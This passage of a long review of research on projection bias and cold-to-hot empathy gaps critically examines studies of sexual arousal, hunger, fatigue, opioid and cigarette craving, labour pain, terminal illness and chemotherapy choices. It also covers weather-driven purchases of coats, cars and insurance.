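| Would you keep trying after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you slip a woman a drug? | 5 | 26 |
| Would you take a date to an expensive restaurant? | 55 | 70 |
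| *Risk* | | |
| Would you use a condom if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner of unknown history? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if you withdraw early? | 92 | 92 |

Arousal raised the men's answers to all five questions about what they would do to get sex. It also made the men less favourable to condoms on all four questions that mentioned them. But it did not affect what they knew about the risks of pregnancy or infection. This suggests that giving men more facts about those risks would not help much, since they still had the facts when aroused but gave them less weight. It also fits Loewenstein's claim that a strong visceral factor crowds out other goals.

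The numbers are average answers on a scale, not probabilities. The rise from 5 to 26 on the question about drugging a woman means that the men's average answer moved from close to "no" to about halfway between "no" and "possibly", not that a quarter of them would do it.

### Did the calm men mispredict?

Ariely and Loewenstein concluded that people have little insight into how arousal affects them. They reasoned that a calm man who understood its effects, and expected to be aroused in the situation described, would give the same answers as he would when aroused. This conclusion depends on what the men imagined, because the questions did not specify how aroused they should suppose themselves to be. A man who answered "no" when calm may have been reporting his present values rather than making a prediction.

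The twelve men who answered three times gave statistically indistinguishable answers the two times they were calm. If being aroused had taught them something lasting about themselves, their second set of calm answers should have moved towards their aroused ones. The result fits Loewenstein's proposition that people soon lose their sense of how strongly a visceral factor influenced them, although a test on twelve men could have detected only a large change.

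The researchers also never observed what the men did. Perhaps arousal only made them more willing to admit to feelings they already had. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that, if so, embarrassing answers should have shifted the most, and they did not. For example, the answer about being excited by contact with an animal rose by 10 points, while the one about sex with a 40-year-old woman rose by 19. The reply is reasonable, but it can't rule out some effect of candour.

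The published tables also contain some errors. The averages for a question about a threesome are 19 and 34, but the table gives the difference as 25 instead of 15. The figures labeled as standard deviations are too small to be consistent with the paper's significance tests. They are almost certainly standard errors, which in a sample of 24 are about a fifth as large, so using them as standard deviations would greatly exaggerate the effect sizes. Neither error changes the direction of the results.

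### Replications with women and with better controls

Unlike the calm men, the aroused men had to scroll through photographs, rate their arousal and masturbate while they answered. Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, pointed out that these extra tasks might have made some of them press keys carelessly. Careless answers would tend to pull the averages towards the middle of the scale. The average did move in that direction, from 36 to 53, on the questions where the original researchers expected a rise.

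Imhoff and Schmidt tested this explanation by adding questions about socially undesirable behaviour unrelated to sex. People normally score low on these, so careless answering would raise their scores on both kinds of question. German students listened through headphones to either erotic or neutral stories. In the first experiment, with 45 men and 39 women, the neutral story was about someone's experiences with cats. In the second, with 41 men and 45 women, the same actress read erotic and neutral stories of similar length and structure, and the two kinds of question came in random order.

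In both experiments, the erotic stories raised scores on the sexual questions but not on the others. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations for men and 0.51 for women in the first experiment, and 0.48 for men and 0.67 for women in the second. It did not differ reliably between men and women in either experiment. These results count against carelessness as an explanation, and against the idea that arousal makes people indifferent to social norms in general.

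These effect sizes depend on excluding some participants. Imhoff and Schmidt excluded people who heard the erotic stories but were not aroused, and people who heard the neutral stories but were aroused. This removed 16 participants from the first experiment and 19 from the second. When they included everyone, the effect on the sexual questions was only just significant in the first experiment and no longer significant in the second (*p* = 0.11).

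The exclusions undo part of the random assignment. The people left in the erotic group were easily aroused by such stories, and they may give more permissive answers whatever state they are in. Imhoff and Schmidt had raised the same objection to earlier studies that measured arousal without causing it. Their own results still lean the same way when everyone is included, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

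The weaker effects may also reflect weaker arousal. Participants who heard the erotic stories in the first experiment rated their arousal at an average of 32 out of 100, whereas the Berkeley students had to reach 75 before they could answer.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that tried to replicate the Berkeley study with 91 men and women, compared explicit video clips with neutral clips and clips that made people angry or amused. It reports that sexual arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original. Crosby et al. (2021) cite two later studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. They also describe two blackjack experiments. In the earlier one, men took more risks after seeing attractive faces, and more so than women did. In the later one, arousal made both sexes take more risks. Imhoff and Schmidt, however, cite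 two experiments from 2011 and 2012 that found no clear overall effect of arousal in men and women.

Together, these studies support the direction of the original result for sexual choices and provide weaker evidence that it extends to women. They give little reason to trust the size of the original effect. More recent work addresses related questions. For example, *In the Heat of the Short-Term Moment* (Wisman and Thomas, 2023) reports that arousal makes men more interested in short-term relationships.

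### Does arousal spread to other decisions?

The Berkeley students also answered hypothetical questions about money, and Ariely and Loewenstein mentioned in a footnote that aroused men tended to be more short-sighted and to take more risks. In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) tested whether arousal affects such non-sexual decisions when the stakes are real. They assigned 91 men to see sexually explicit images and 53 to see pictures of ordinary objects such as office supplies. Each man made 80 decisions, with a new image before each one, and was paid according to one chosen at random. For example, he might choose between $10 now and $10.50 in a week, or between a healthy snack and an unhealthy one.

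The men rated the explicit images much more exciting, but the images had almost no effect on their patience, their choice of snack or their arithmetic. The images led the men to take slightly more risks when they stood to gain money, but not when they stood to lose it. They also made the men somewhat more susceptible to anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate.

This surprised Jahedi and colleagues, because three earlier papers had found that men became much more impatient about money after seeing sexual images or pictures of attractive women. Their sample was larger than those of most earlier experiments. A brief image before each decision may arouse people less than the Berkeley procedure, so the result doesn't show that strong arousal would have no effect. But it fits Loewenstein's view that a visceral factor mainly increases the desire for whatever would satisfy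 it, since money and snacks do little to satisfy sexual arousal.

### Tired workers and future work

Choices about work have real consequences, and researchers can vary people's tiredness by giving them more to do. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. The participants decided how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates.

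Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern, since effort counts fully today and is discounted if it comes later. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that people discount everything that is not immediate by an extra factor of 0.83, which would make a task next week seem only about four-fifths as burdensome as the same task now.

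The participants also predicted how much work they would choose to do when the time came. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that participants foresaw only 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. Someone whose present bias would lead them to choose ten fewer tasks on the day expected to choose only one or two fewer. Bernheim and Rangel's model assumes that addicts know their weaknesses. These participants were not addicts, but the result shows that people can keep underestimating their present bias even on a task they repeat week after week.

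Separately from present bias, Augenblick and Rabin found evidence of projection bias. Participants wanted to do 4 to 12 percent less work when they were tired from the tasks than when they were fresh. Present tiredness is a poor reason to take on less work for next week, when one will have rested. This study improves on the snack experiment in one respect, because workers who misjudge their future tiredness lose wages or commit themselves to work they will dislike.

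We can't compare the 4 to 12 percent directly with the α from Amsterdam, because calculating α also requires knowing how much tiredness changes the amount of work people want to do immediately. A 6 percent reduction in planned work would imply an α of 0.5 if tiredness reduced the work people wanted to do immediately by 12 percent, but only 0.2 if the reduction were 30 percent.

### Judging other people and one's past self

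Tiredness also affects how people judge others. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) asked one group of people who had been working on a tedious task how much more of it they were willing to do. Some had done only a few tasks and were fairly fresh, while others were tired. The tired workers were less willing to continue, according to *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias* (2021), an earlier version of the paper.

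A second group, who also worked on the task, then guessed how willing the fresh and the tired workers had been. Their guesses leaned towards their own current feelings about the task, even though the difference between their state and the workers' was obvious. The result suggests that people need more than information about another person's condition to judge it accurately.

Van Boven and Loewenstein found a similar error with thirst. As Schilbach describes the experiment, they approached people at a gym before or after vigorous exercise and asked them to read about three hikers lost in Colorado with little food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely to mention the hikers' thirst before their hunger, to think that thirst would be more unpleasant than hunger, and to say that the hikers would regret not packing water. They gave similar answers about how they would feel in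 the hikers' place.

Exercise makes people hot and tired as well as thirsty, so the two groups differed in more than thirst. The thirsty people may also have been thinking about water, without having any better or worse idea of how bad thirst is. But their answers shifted specifically towards thirst, rather than towards judging the hikers worse off in every respect. One would expect this pattern if they used their own present feelings to imagine the hikers'.

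Nordgren and colleagues, in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, studied how people explain past behaviour. People who were tired attributed it mainly to visceral influences such as tiredness. Those who were not tired underestimated these influences and gave other explanations. This happened whether they were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. Telling them to correct for their present state did not help.

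Participants who blamed a poor performance on a visceral state were more satisfied with it than those who blamed their own character. Someone who is rested may therefore be too hard on herself for what she did when exhausted. Loewenstein had based his proposition about forgetting largely on how people remember pain. Nordgren and his colleagues tested it more directly by asking what people thought had caused the behaviour rather than how vividly they could recall the feeling.

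Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt later called people's tendency to overestimate how well they can control their impulses "restraint bias". This error can cause harm even before a person enters a hot state. Someone who is confident that she can resist cigarettes sees no need to avoid parties where people smoke, so she faces more temptation than someone who expects to give in. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, she chooses exposure because she underestimates her chance of entering the hot mode.

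### Which answer is right?

An experimenter who makes some people hungry can show that hunger changed their choices, but not which choices were better. Among the Amsterdam employees choosing a late-afternoon snack, 56 percent wanted something unhealthy when they chose in advance while full, 78 percent when they chose in advance while hungry, and about 90 percent when they were hungry and the food was in front of them. The calculation of α treats the 78 percent as correct because those people planned in the same state in which they would eat.

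If the employees' considered aim was to eat well, however, the sated planners may have benefited from underestimating how much they would want chocolate, because it led them to order more fruit. Read and van Leeuwen noticed that people who had planned to eat fruit were somewhat more likely to end up eating it, even when they were hungry. Someone who predicted her hunger perfectly might have ordered the chocolate, so a more accurate prediction is not always a better guide to what someone should choose.

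Some experiments allow people's answers to be checked. In a study that Read and van Leeuwen describe, Read and Loewenstein asked people about the pain of holding a hand in ice-cold water. Those who had not felt the pain greatly underestimated it. Researchers could also check the transcription workers' predictions against what the workers did. The Berkeley study did not compare the students' answers with their behaviour. Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that the aroused men predicted their behaviour better than the calm men did, but acknowledged that they could not tell without observing it.

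Even if they were right, it would not follow that the aroused preference should govern. If a man accurately predicts that he would not stop to fetch a condom, his prediction gives him no reason to go without one. His calm answer may be a poor prediction and still be the one he would want to follow. An accurate prediction is useful to him because he can prepare by carrying a condom.

### Mild states and strong ones

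Most experimenters can create only mild states, because stronger ones would be dangerous or cruel. The Amsterdam employees had last eaten a few hours earlier, and the students in Germany were moderately aroused by a story. Loewenstein's theory implies that strong visceral factors differ from mild ones in kind as well as in degree. If so, we can't estimate the effects of severe hunger by scaling up the effects of mild hunger.

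Volunteers may also differ from other people. Jahedi and colleagues had to tell potential participants that they might see explicit images, and could not say whether this attracted men who were unusually sensitive to such images or men who expected to be unaffected.

The Minnesota starvation experiment, carried out around the end of the Second World War, went much further than a modern ethics committee would allow. According to Schilbach, the researchers wanted to learn how best to feed people who had been starving, so they first gave healthy volunteers very little food for a long period. The men became obsessed with food and lost interest in almost everything else, much as Loewenstein's theory would predict.

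They also bought old books, second-hand clothes and knick-knacks that they could hardly afford, and were often puzzled afterwards about why they had wanted them. The theory does not predict these purchases so easily, since a craving for food does not explain them. These are observations of a few men without a well-fed comparison group, but they suggest that an extreme state can disturb preferences for things unrelated to what a person lacks. To study such states without causing them, researchers have to work with people who are already in them.

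## Studies of patients in craving, in pain or near death

A woman in labour or a man dying of cancer is under far more strain than an office worker who wants a snack. Many patients have also been in the same state before, such as long-term heroin users, who have had hundreds of cravings, and women having a second child. If people misjudge hot states only because those states are unfamiliar, these patients should judge them well.

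The drawback is that researchers can't choose who gets cancer. Sometimes they can choose when to question a patient, for example before or after a dose of medicine, which comes close to an experiment. Otherwise they have to compare ill people with healthy ones, or follow the same people as their condition changes.

### Craving for heroin

Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied 13 heroin-dependent patients taking buprenorphine, a replacement opioid that prevents withdrawal. According to Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, the patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, to be received five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue and they would be craving the drug. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they chose just before taking their present dose, while craving, but at $35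 when they chose just after it.

The patients would be in the same condition in five days whichever price they gave, so the difference came from their state when they chose. If we treat $60 as the accurate price, we can put a lower limit on α, the strength of projection bias. Let *x* be what an extra dose would be worth to a patient who was not craving when he received it. Then

35 = (1 − α) × 60 + α*x*.

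If *x* were 0, α would be 25/60, or 0.42, and any higher *x* makes α larger. For example, if *x* were $20, α would be 25/40, or 0.63. The calculation is rough because it uses medians from 13 people, but it doesn't suggest that they foresaw craving any better than the Amsterdam employees foresaw hunger.

*Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002) describes 13 patients on a similar eight-week programme. The two research teams overlap, so the patients were probably the same, and the two papers are not independent evidence. The patients had been dependent on opioids for an average of 12 years. If they still underestimated craving after so long, the cue-triggered model's assumption that addicts foresee their own risk looks doubtful even for experienced users.

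To vary craving safely, the researchers gave patients five daily doses of buprenorphine at once, which prevents withdrawal for about four days. On the fifth day, patients answered questions either before their next dose or two hours after it. Each patient did this eight times, four before the dose and four after, in random order. Before the dose, patients had wider pupils, a physical sign of withdrawal, and reported more symptoms. But the withdrawal was mild, so the study doesn't show what people want when craving is at its worst.

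Another 13 people dropped out, or had to leave because they had used opioids. Giordano and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and the 13 who stayed in age, years of dependence or daily heroin use, and concluded that those who left would probably have given similar answers. That conclusion is doubtful, because people who can't stay off heroin for a study may well have stronger cravings, and groups this small could differ a lot without the difference being statistically significant.

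Patients made hypothetical choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. After a dose, a 62-week wait halved the value they placed on $1,000. Before the dose, a 33-week wait had the same effect. For the amount of heroin that $1,000 would buy, the wait that halved its value was 21 weeks after a dose and 12 weeks before.

Craving therefore increased patients' discounting of money as well as heroin, by a similar proportion. As with the fasting students, the effect on money doesn't fit a strict version of Loewenstein's theory, though money can buy heroin just as it can buy food. Giordano and colleagues doubted that patients were simply treating money as heroin, because patients discounted heroin two to three times as fast as money. They accepted, however, that money might be a partial substitute. The answers also depend partly on how well patients could imagine their former selves,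 because researchers told them to choose as they would have before treatment or while using drugs.

### Craving for cigarettes

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), Michael Sayette and his colleagues compared smokers' predictions with what they later felt, whereas Badger and his colleagues had compared one advance choice with another. Sayette's team divided 98 smokers into three groups. The first group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how they would respond in a second session when they would again be craving one. The second group made the same prediction while their craving was low. A comparison group experienced strong craving without having made predictions, so the researchers could check whether predicting changed later responses.

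Smokers who made their predictions when their craving was low underestimated how much they would value smoking in the second session, but those who made them while craving did not. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, a press release about the study, Sayette said that smokers who aren't craving fail to appreciate how powerful their cravings will be. Most smokers who decide to quit make that decision when they aren't craving, so they may prepare too little for their cravings.

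As with heroin, people who knew the hot state well still showed a cold-to-hot gap. But the smokers predicted only one session of craving, and the study didn't test how well they could have predicted whether they would still be smoking in a year.

### Pain in childbirth

Labour is a natural test of the same kind, because women can say what pain relief they want both before and after the pain starts. In a small study published in 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. He asked them about a month before the birth, in early labour, in active labour and about a month afterwards.

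Before the birth and in early labour, the women generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, when the pain was much worse, their preference shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after delivery, it had shifted back. Even women who had been through childbirth before reversed their preference.

A month after labour, the women again preferred to avoid anaesthesia. If labour had taught them that it was worth having, they should still have thought so. It seems more likely that their wants changed with the pain and then changed back, although they may also have forgotten how bad the pain was, as Loewenstein's sixth proposition predicts. The study can't separate these explanations because either would lead a woman to prefer avoiding anaesthesia once she feels well.

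It also matters whether the women's first answers were forecasts or hopes. *More in hope than expectation* (2008), a review by Joanne Lally and colleagues of later research on what women expect of labour and pain relief, found that women tended to underestimate the pain, and that many who hoped to manage without pain relief needed it. But some women hoped for a birth without drugs while expecting that they might want them. If such a woman asks for an epidural, she has given up a hope, but her forecast wasn't wrong. A birth plan that records only what a woman would like leaves out what she expected, so it can't be used to tell whether she forecast badly.

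Researchers could find out whether a woman mispredicted what she would want in labour by asking her before the birth what she wants and what she thinks she will ask for when labour is at its worst. If her second answer turned out to be wrong, she would have mispredicted. If it was right but differed from the first, she would have foreseen the conflict between her preferences, and the separate question would be whether her earlier refusal should bind the people treating her.

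### The will to live

Some dying patients want to live in the morning but not in the evening. *Will to live in the terminally ill* (Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues, 1999) measured these changes in cancer patients receiving palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure the disease. Of 585 patients admitted to a hospital unit, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. Twice a day, they marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line.

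The median change in the patients' will to live was less than 10 millimetres at every interval, and on that measure the researchers described the will to live as stable. Each patient's largest 12-hour change averaged 33 millimetres, and the largest change between ratings 30 days apart averaged 68 millimetres. Some accounts of the study say that the will to live moved by about 30 percent in 12 hours, which makes the average largest change sound like a typical one.

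People who give many ratings can be expected to show at least one large change. The average patient stayed 22 days, long enough for about 43 changes between ratings. If these changes followed a bell curve and half of them were smaller than 8 millimetres, the largest of the 43 would still average nearly 30 millimetres. Some of the reported swings could therefore come from patients marking the line imprecisely, though others may have been real and very distressing.

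Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being were the best predictors of a patient's will to live, and their relative importance changed as death approached. Anxiety and breathlessness can come and go within hours, as visceral factors do. If these symptoms weaken the will to live, treating them might restore it. But these are correlations, and a patient who has lost the wish to live may also rate everything else as worse.

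In a later analysis reported by *Psychiatric News*, Chochinov and Douglas Tataryn sorted the same patients by the overall trend in their will to live. Julião, Antunes and colleagues did the same in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025) with 107 inpatients in Portugal and Spain, who rated their will to live daily for 30 days. The table gives the percentage of patients with each pattern.

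| Will to live | Canada | Portugal and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | 58 | 54 |
| Steadily moderate | 11 | 17 |
| Steadily low | 3 | 4 |
| Falling | 18 | 22 |
| Rising | 10 | 3 |

In both places, more than half of the patients kept a strong will to live. This similarity is reassuring because the samples differed, as the Iberian patients had to have a prognosis of at least three months. However, both studies excluded patients who were too ill or confused to answer, whose wishes may change the most.

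These categories also hide short-term swings. Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings, so someone who alternated between wanting to live and wanting to die could count as "steadily moderate". Patients rated their will to live from 0 (strongest) to 10 (none), but the line for one of them, a 38-year-old woman with stomach cancer, starts below 0 and ends above 10. The scale didn't allow such ratings, so her will to live must have collapsed more suddenly than the line suggests.

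None of these patients predicted how they would feel later, so the studies show that the will to live can fluctuate, but not that people misjudge the fluctuation. A patient in despair at night may know from experience that he will probably feel better in the morning. Also, not every loss of the will to live resembles a passing hot state. PsychiatryOnline's *Psychological Factors Outweigh Physical in Patients' Will to Live* (2005) describes another study by Chochinov's team, which linked the loss mainly to hopelessness, lost dignity and distress about being a burden to others. Such feelings can last for months, and they may include an accurate judgement of the patient's situation.

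### Chemotherapy before and after diagnosis

In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) asked cancer patients and a matched group of people without cancer what benefit would make harsh treatment worthwhile. Of the patients, 42 percent would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live about three months longer, compared with 10 percent of the people without cancer.

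The gap between 10 percent and 42 percent may arise because healthy people can't imagine how much three months will matter to them when they are dying. It could also reflect differences between the two groups, which were made up of different people. Matching made the groups similar in some respects, but the patients were about to start treatment, and someone who has agreed to chemotherapy has a reason to believe it worthwhile. Patients who had refused treatment would be missing from such a group.

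The researchers gave half the patients the same questionnaire again three months into treatment. Comparing the two sets of answers can show whether experience of chemotherapy changes people's minds, but not what the diagnosis did, because nobody had questioned these patients before they became ill.

Other patients have been less willing to accept treatment. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed people who had already had chemotherapy for lung cancer. They described a patient who would live for four months without treatment, and asked how much extra life would justify the side effects. The median answer was nine months if the side effects were severe, and only 22 percent chose chemotherapy for a gain of three months. These patients had a different disease from Slevin's and already knew what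 the treatment was like, so their answers don't refute Slevin's result. But they do show that illness alone doesn't make patients agree on how much three extra months are worth.

### Adaptation and arousal

Fear after a diagnosis may be a hot state, but people also adapt to being ill. Arousal, such as craving or labour pain, rises and falls within hours or days, and the person's wants usually return to what they were. Adaptation is slower and tends to last, because it is a response to changed circumstances. A dialysis patient who has come to find life tolerable, for example, still finds it tolerable when she is calm.

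Healthy people seem to underestimate how well people adapt to illness. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance that rated quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). People who weren't patients predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on long-term dialysis, while dialysis patients rated theirs at 0.56.

This could explain why healthy people and patients make different choices about chemotherapy, even if neither group feels fear or craving. Suppose, using the dialysis figures, that a healthy person expects life with cancer to have a quality of 0.39, and a patient finds it to be 0.56. Three more months are then worth 1.17 months of perfect health to the healthy person and 1.68 to the patient. If both consider the side effects as bad as losing 1.4 months of perfect health, the healthy person will refuse the treatment and the patient will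 accept it.

Patients in the dialysis comparison may use the scale differently from healthy people. Someone who spends her days among very ill people might call her life 0.56 when a healthy person living the same life would call it 0.39. But when Loewenstein and colleagues defined the scale more precisely, the gap widened. It also widened when researchers encouraged healthy people to think about the rest of life, because their estimates fell. This counts against the suggestion that they exaggerate the effect of dialysis because the question focuses their attention on it. Getting them to think carefully about adaptation brought their estimates closer to the patients' ratings.

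Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Christopher Jepson, Loewenstein and Peter Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year's time, with and without a transplant. A year later, those who had received one were less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those still waiting were happier than they had predicted. These errors ran in opposite directions, so general pessimism can't explain them. Both groups seem to have expected the transplant to make more difference than it did. Projection bias would produce this error if people underestimate how far they will get used to their circumstances.

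Arousal and adaptation call for different checks. A doctor can check whether a patient's wish comes from arousal by asking her again when the pain or panic has eased. Asking again the next day won't detect adaptation, because adapting may take months and a patient who has already adapted will keep giving the same answer.

### Explanations other than misprediction

Hyperbolic discounting might seem to explain why craving patients offered more for buprenorphine, but both the cash and the dose were five days away. The discounting experiment lets us check this. Giordano and colleagues used the formula

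*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the present value of an amount *A* after a delay *D*, and a larger *k* means steeper discounting. The value halves when *D* equals 1/*k*. For craving patients, *k* was therefore about 1/12 per week for heroin and 1/33 for money. After a dose, it was 1/21 and 1/62.

At these rates, a five-day delay reduces heroin to 94.4 percent of its immediate value and money to 97.9 percent for a craving patient. For a patient who has had his dose, the figures are 96.7 and 98.9 percent. If patients discount buprenorphine as they do heroin, craving should have lowered the cash price of the future dose by about 1 percent, but the price was about 70 percent higher.

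Discounting is a more serious rival explanation in the childbirth study, and Christensen-Szalanski himself favoured it. Loewenstein objected that discounting should make some women change their minds as the birth approached, before the pain began. His objection works against a smooth discount curve, but not against the simpler version he also discussed, in which everything that isn't immediate gets the same extra discount, *γ*.

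Suppose that relief from pain is worth 10 to a woman and that the drawbacks of anaesthesia, which she will feel after the birth, amount to 12. If *γ* is 0.6, then a month beforehand she compares 6 with 7.2 and plans to refuse. During labour the relief is immediate but the drawbacks are still to come, so she compares 10 with 7.2 and accepts. She changes her mind when the pain starts, even if she has forecast the pain perfectly. Asking women what they expected to choose would help here too, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because people can also fail to foresee their own discounting.

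New information probably explains part of the difference over chemotherapy. A diagnosis gives a person reason to read about the disease and to think about death in detail. But Slevin's team also questioned cancer specialists, who knew more about the harsh treatment than the patients did, and few of them would have accepted it. Information explains even less in the buprenorphine study, where patients went back and forth between the two states for eight weeks. By the later sessions, they can have learned little from one more day without a dose.

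The studies of childbirth and kidney transplants followed the same people through the change, so differences between people can't explain their results. Such differences remain a problem for Slevin's comparison and for the dialysis ratings. The transplant ratings may still be misleading, because a patient's idea of a good quality of life may shift over a year. She might then give a lower number to a life that is just as good as she had predicted.

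The hardest explanation to rule out is that people's values differ between the two states and they predict their later wants correctly. A patient who has just had his dose may order less buprenorphine for next week because he wants to depend on it less, even though he knows he will want more when the time comes. Choices alone can't distinguish this from a bad forecast. The smokers' study comes closer to doing so, because smokers predicted their own later responses and the researchers could see how wrong the predictions were.

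Researchers could also ask healthy people what proportion of cancer patients would accept chemotherapy, and whether they would accept it themselves if they became ill. If most guessed about four in ten and thought they might well accept it too, they would have foreseen the change, and their present refusal would express what they value while healthy. If they guessed one in ten, they would have misjudged the patients, and probably themselves.

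## Evidence from purchases and from compulsory waiting periods

Shoppers who change their minds can often return a purchase, and sellers record these returns. Economists have used the records to look for projection bias outside laboratories and hospitals, in decisions people made with their own money and without knowing they would be studied.

Much of this research uses the weather, which shoppers cannot control and which affects how attractive many goods feel. A thick coat feels more valuable on a freezing day than on a mild one. But it will last for several winters, and today's temperature is almost no help in predicting how cold they will be. A buyer without projection bias should therefore nearly ignore it. Being able to wear the coat straight away justifies giving today's temperature some weight, but not much for something that lasts so long. If someone keeps a convertible for five years,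 one fine week is less than half a percent of that time.

People have good reasons to buy more coats in December than in June, so researchers compare unusual weather with what is normal for the same place and time of year. Someone who orders a coat in Chicago on a bitterly cold 10 December has much the same winter ahead as someone who orders one on a mild 10 December.

### Coats that come back

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied returns from more than two million orders for cold-weather clothing and gear from an American outdoor company. They looked at returns because a rise in orders on cold days would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. The cold may simply remind people that they need a coat. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the customer was 3.95 percent more likely to return the item. This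 is a relative increase, so if customers returned 150 of every 1,000 coats ordered on mild days, they would return about 156 of every 1,000 ordered on days 30°F colder.

Projection bias explains the extra returns as follows. Suppose a coat costs 100, measured in utility, and α is 0.4. Over its lifetime the coat will be worth 95 to a customer, but it would be worth 120 if every day were as cold as today. She expects it to be worth 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 120 = 105, so she orders it. When the parcel arrives on an ordinary day, she sees that the coat is worth only 95 and sends it back, provided the postage and trouble amount to less than 5.

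The 3.95 percent is not itself a measure of α. As with the snacks in Amsterdam, a large bias may change few choices, because it affects only people who are close to indifferent. Some of them also keep a coat they regret because returning it is a nuisance. Conlin and colleagues estimated α at between about 0.3 and 0.5 by fitting a full model of ordering and returning to the same data. This is close to the rough values of 0.31 and 0.42 from the office workers in Amsterdam, although the model has to make assumptions about things the company could not record, such as how much trouble it was for customers to return a parcel.

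### Convertibles, four-wheel drive and swimming pools

A car costs far more than a coat, so buyers have more reason to think carefully. In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse, Pope and colleagues examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and 4 million house purchases in the United States. They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people chose a convertible, a four-wheel-drive car or a black car, which gets hotter in the sun. When the temperature was 10°F above normal, convertibles' share of sales was roughly 3 percent higher than usual. After a snowstorm of about ten inches, the share of vehicles sold with four-wheel drive rose by roughly 6 percent over the next two or three weeks.

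These increases are also relative. If 26 of every 1,000 cars sold in a normal week were convertibles, a 3 percent rise would add less than one convertible per 1,000 cars. Most car buyers would not choose a convertible however warm the day, so the effect on the few who might must be much larger than the average effect.

Buyers also paid more for a swimming pool or central air conditioning when they agreed to buy a house in summer than in winter. This evidence is weaker because it compares seasons rather than normal and unusual weather. Someone who buys in June can swim within weeks instead of waiting half a year, as a December buyer must, and people who particularly want a pool may house-hunt in summer. Neither explanation applies to a comparison between a warm week in April and the cold weeks on either side of it.

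The sales figures show that the weather affected people's choices but not that they regretted them, because buyers usually can't return a car when the weather changes. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), the published version of the car study, is accordingly more cautious about the cause. It no longer mentions projection bias in its title and discusses it alongside present bias and salience.

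### Health insurance on smoggy days

Insurance with a free cancellation period lets researchers observe both the purchase and the change of mind. In a 2018 paper, Tom Chang, Wei Huang and Yongxiang Wang studied sales of health insurance in China, where buyers could cancel without charge for a short time after signing. When air pollution on a given day was one standard deviation higher, people bought 7.2 percent more policies. When pollution during the cancellation period was one standard deviation lower than on the day of purchase, buyers were 4 percent more likely to cancel.

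A resident of a Chinese city learns very little from one smoggy day about how ill she will be over the life of an insurance policy. But the smog may make her cough, and coughing changes how she thinks about illness. According to the projection bias account, on the smoggy day she overestimates how much she will value the insurance, then corrects her estimate when the air clears.

But her second estimate may be no better than her first. If clean air leads her to underestimate how much she will value the policy, she might cancel one she was right to buy. The cancellations show that people's valuations both rose and fell with pollution, but not which valuation was more accurate.

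### Timing, learning and attention

Unusual weather could affect purchases without anyone mispredicting their own tastes, by leading people to buy earlier than they had planned. Someone who meant to buy a convertible in June may buy it during a warm spell in April. Dealers would then sell fewer convertibles later in the year, and the total would not change. This explanation can account for some extra sales, but not for extra returns. Buying a coat in November instead of December gives a person no reason to return it, just as taking out insurance a week early gives her no reason to cancel it.

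Buyers may also learn something from the conditions that day, but learning explains the coat orders and insurance cancellations poorly. A driver who gets stuck in the snow finds out that she needs four-wheel drive, and she can try a convertible with the roof down only on a fine day. But if customers had learned something true from the cold about their need for a coat, those who ordered on cold days should have been more likely to keep it. Similarly, whatever people learned about the health risks of pollution on a smoggy Monday would still be true on a clear Thursday, so it would give them no reason to cancel their insurance.

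A third possibility is that people misjudge the weather rather than their tastes. Someone who assumes that a warm spell will last is wrong about the state she will be in, not about how much she will enjoy something in that state. Buchheim and Kolaska studied online orders for advance tickets to an outdoor cinema, each valid for one particular showing. The weather on the day of the order doesn't affect how enjoyable the showing will be, and customers could look up a forecast for that evening, but the current weather still influenced their orders. This clearly shows that an irrelevant condition affects choice, but we can't determine from it whether customers expected too much sunshine or overestimated how much they would enjoy a damp evening.

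Salience is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from projection bias. On a cold day, a coat's warmth may stand out so much that a customer gives too little thought to its price or fit. When the weather turns mild, she notices the high price or poor fit and returns the coat. Both theories therefore predict returns and cancellations.

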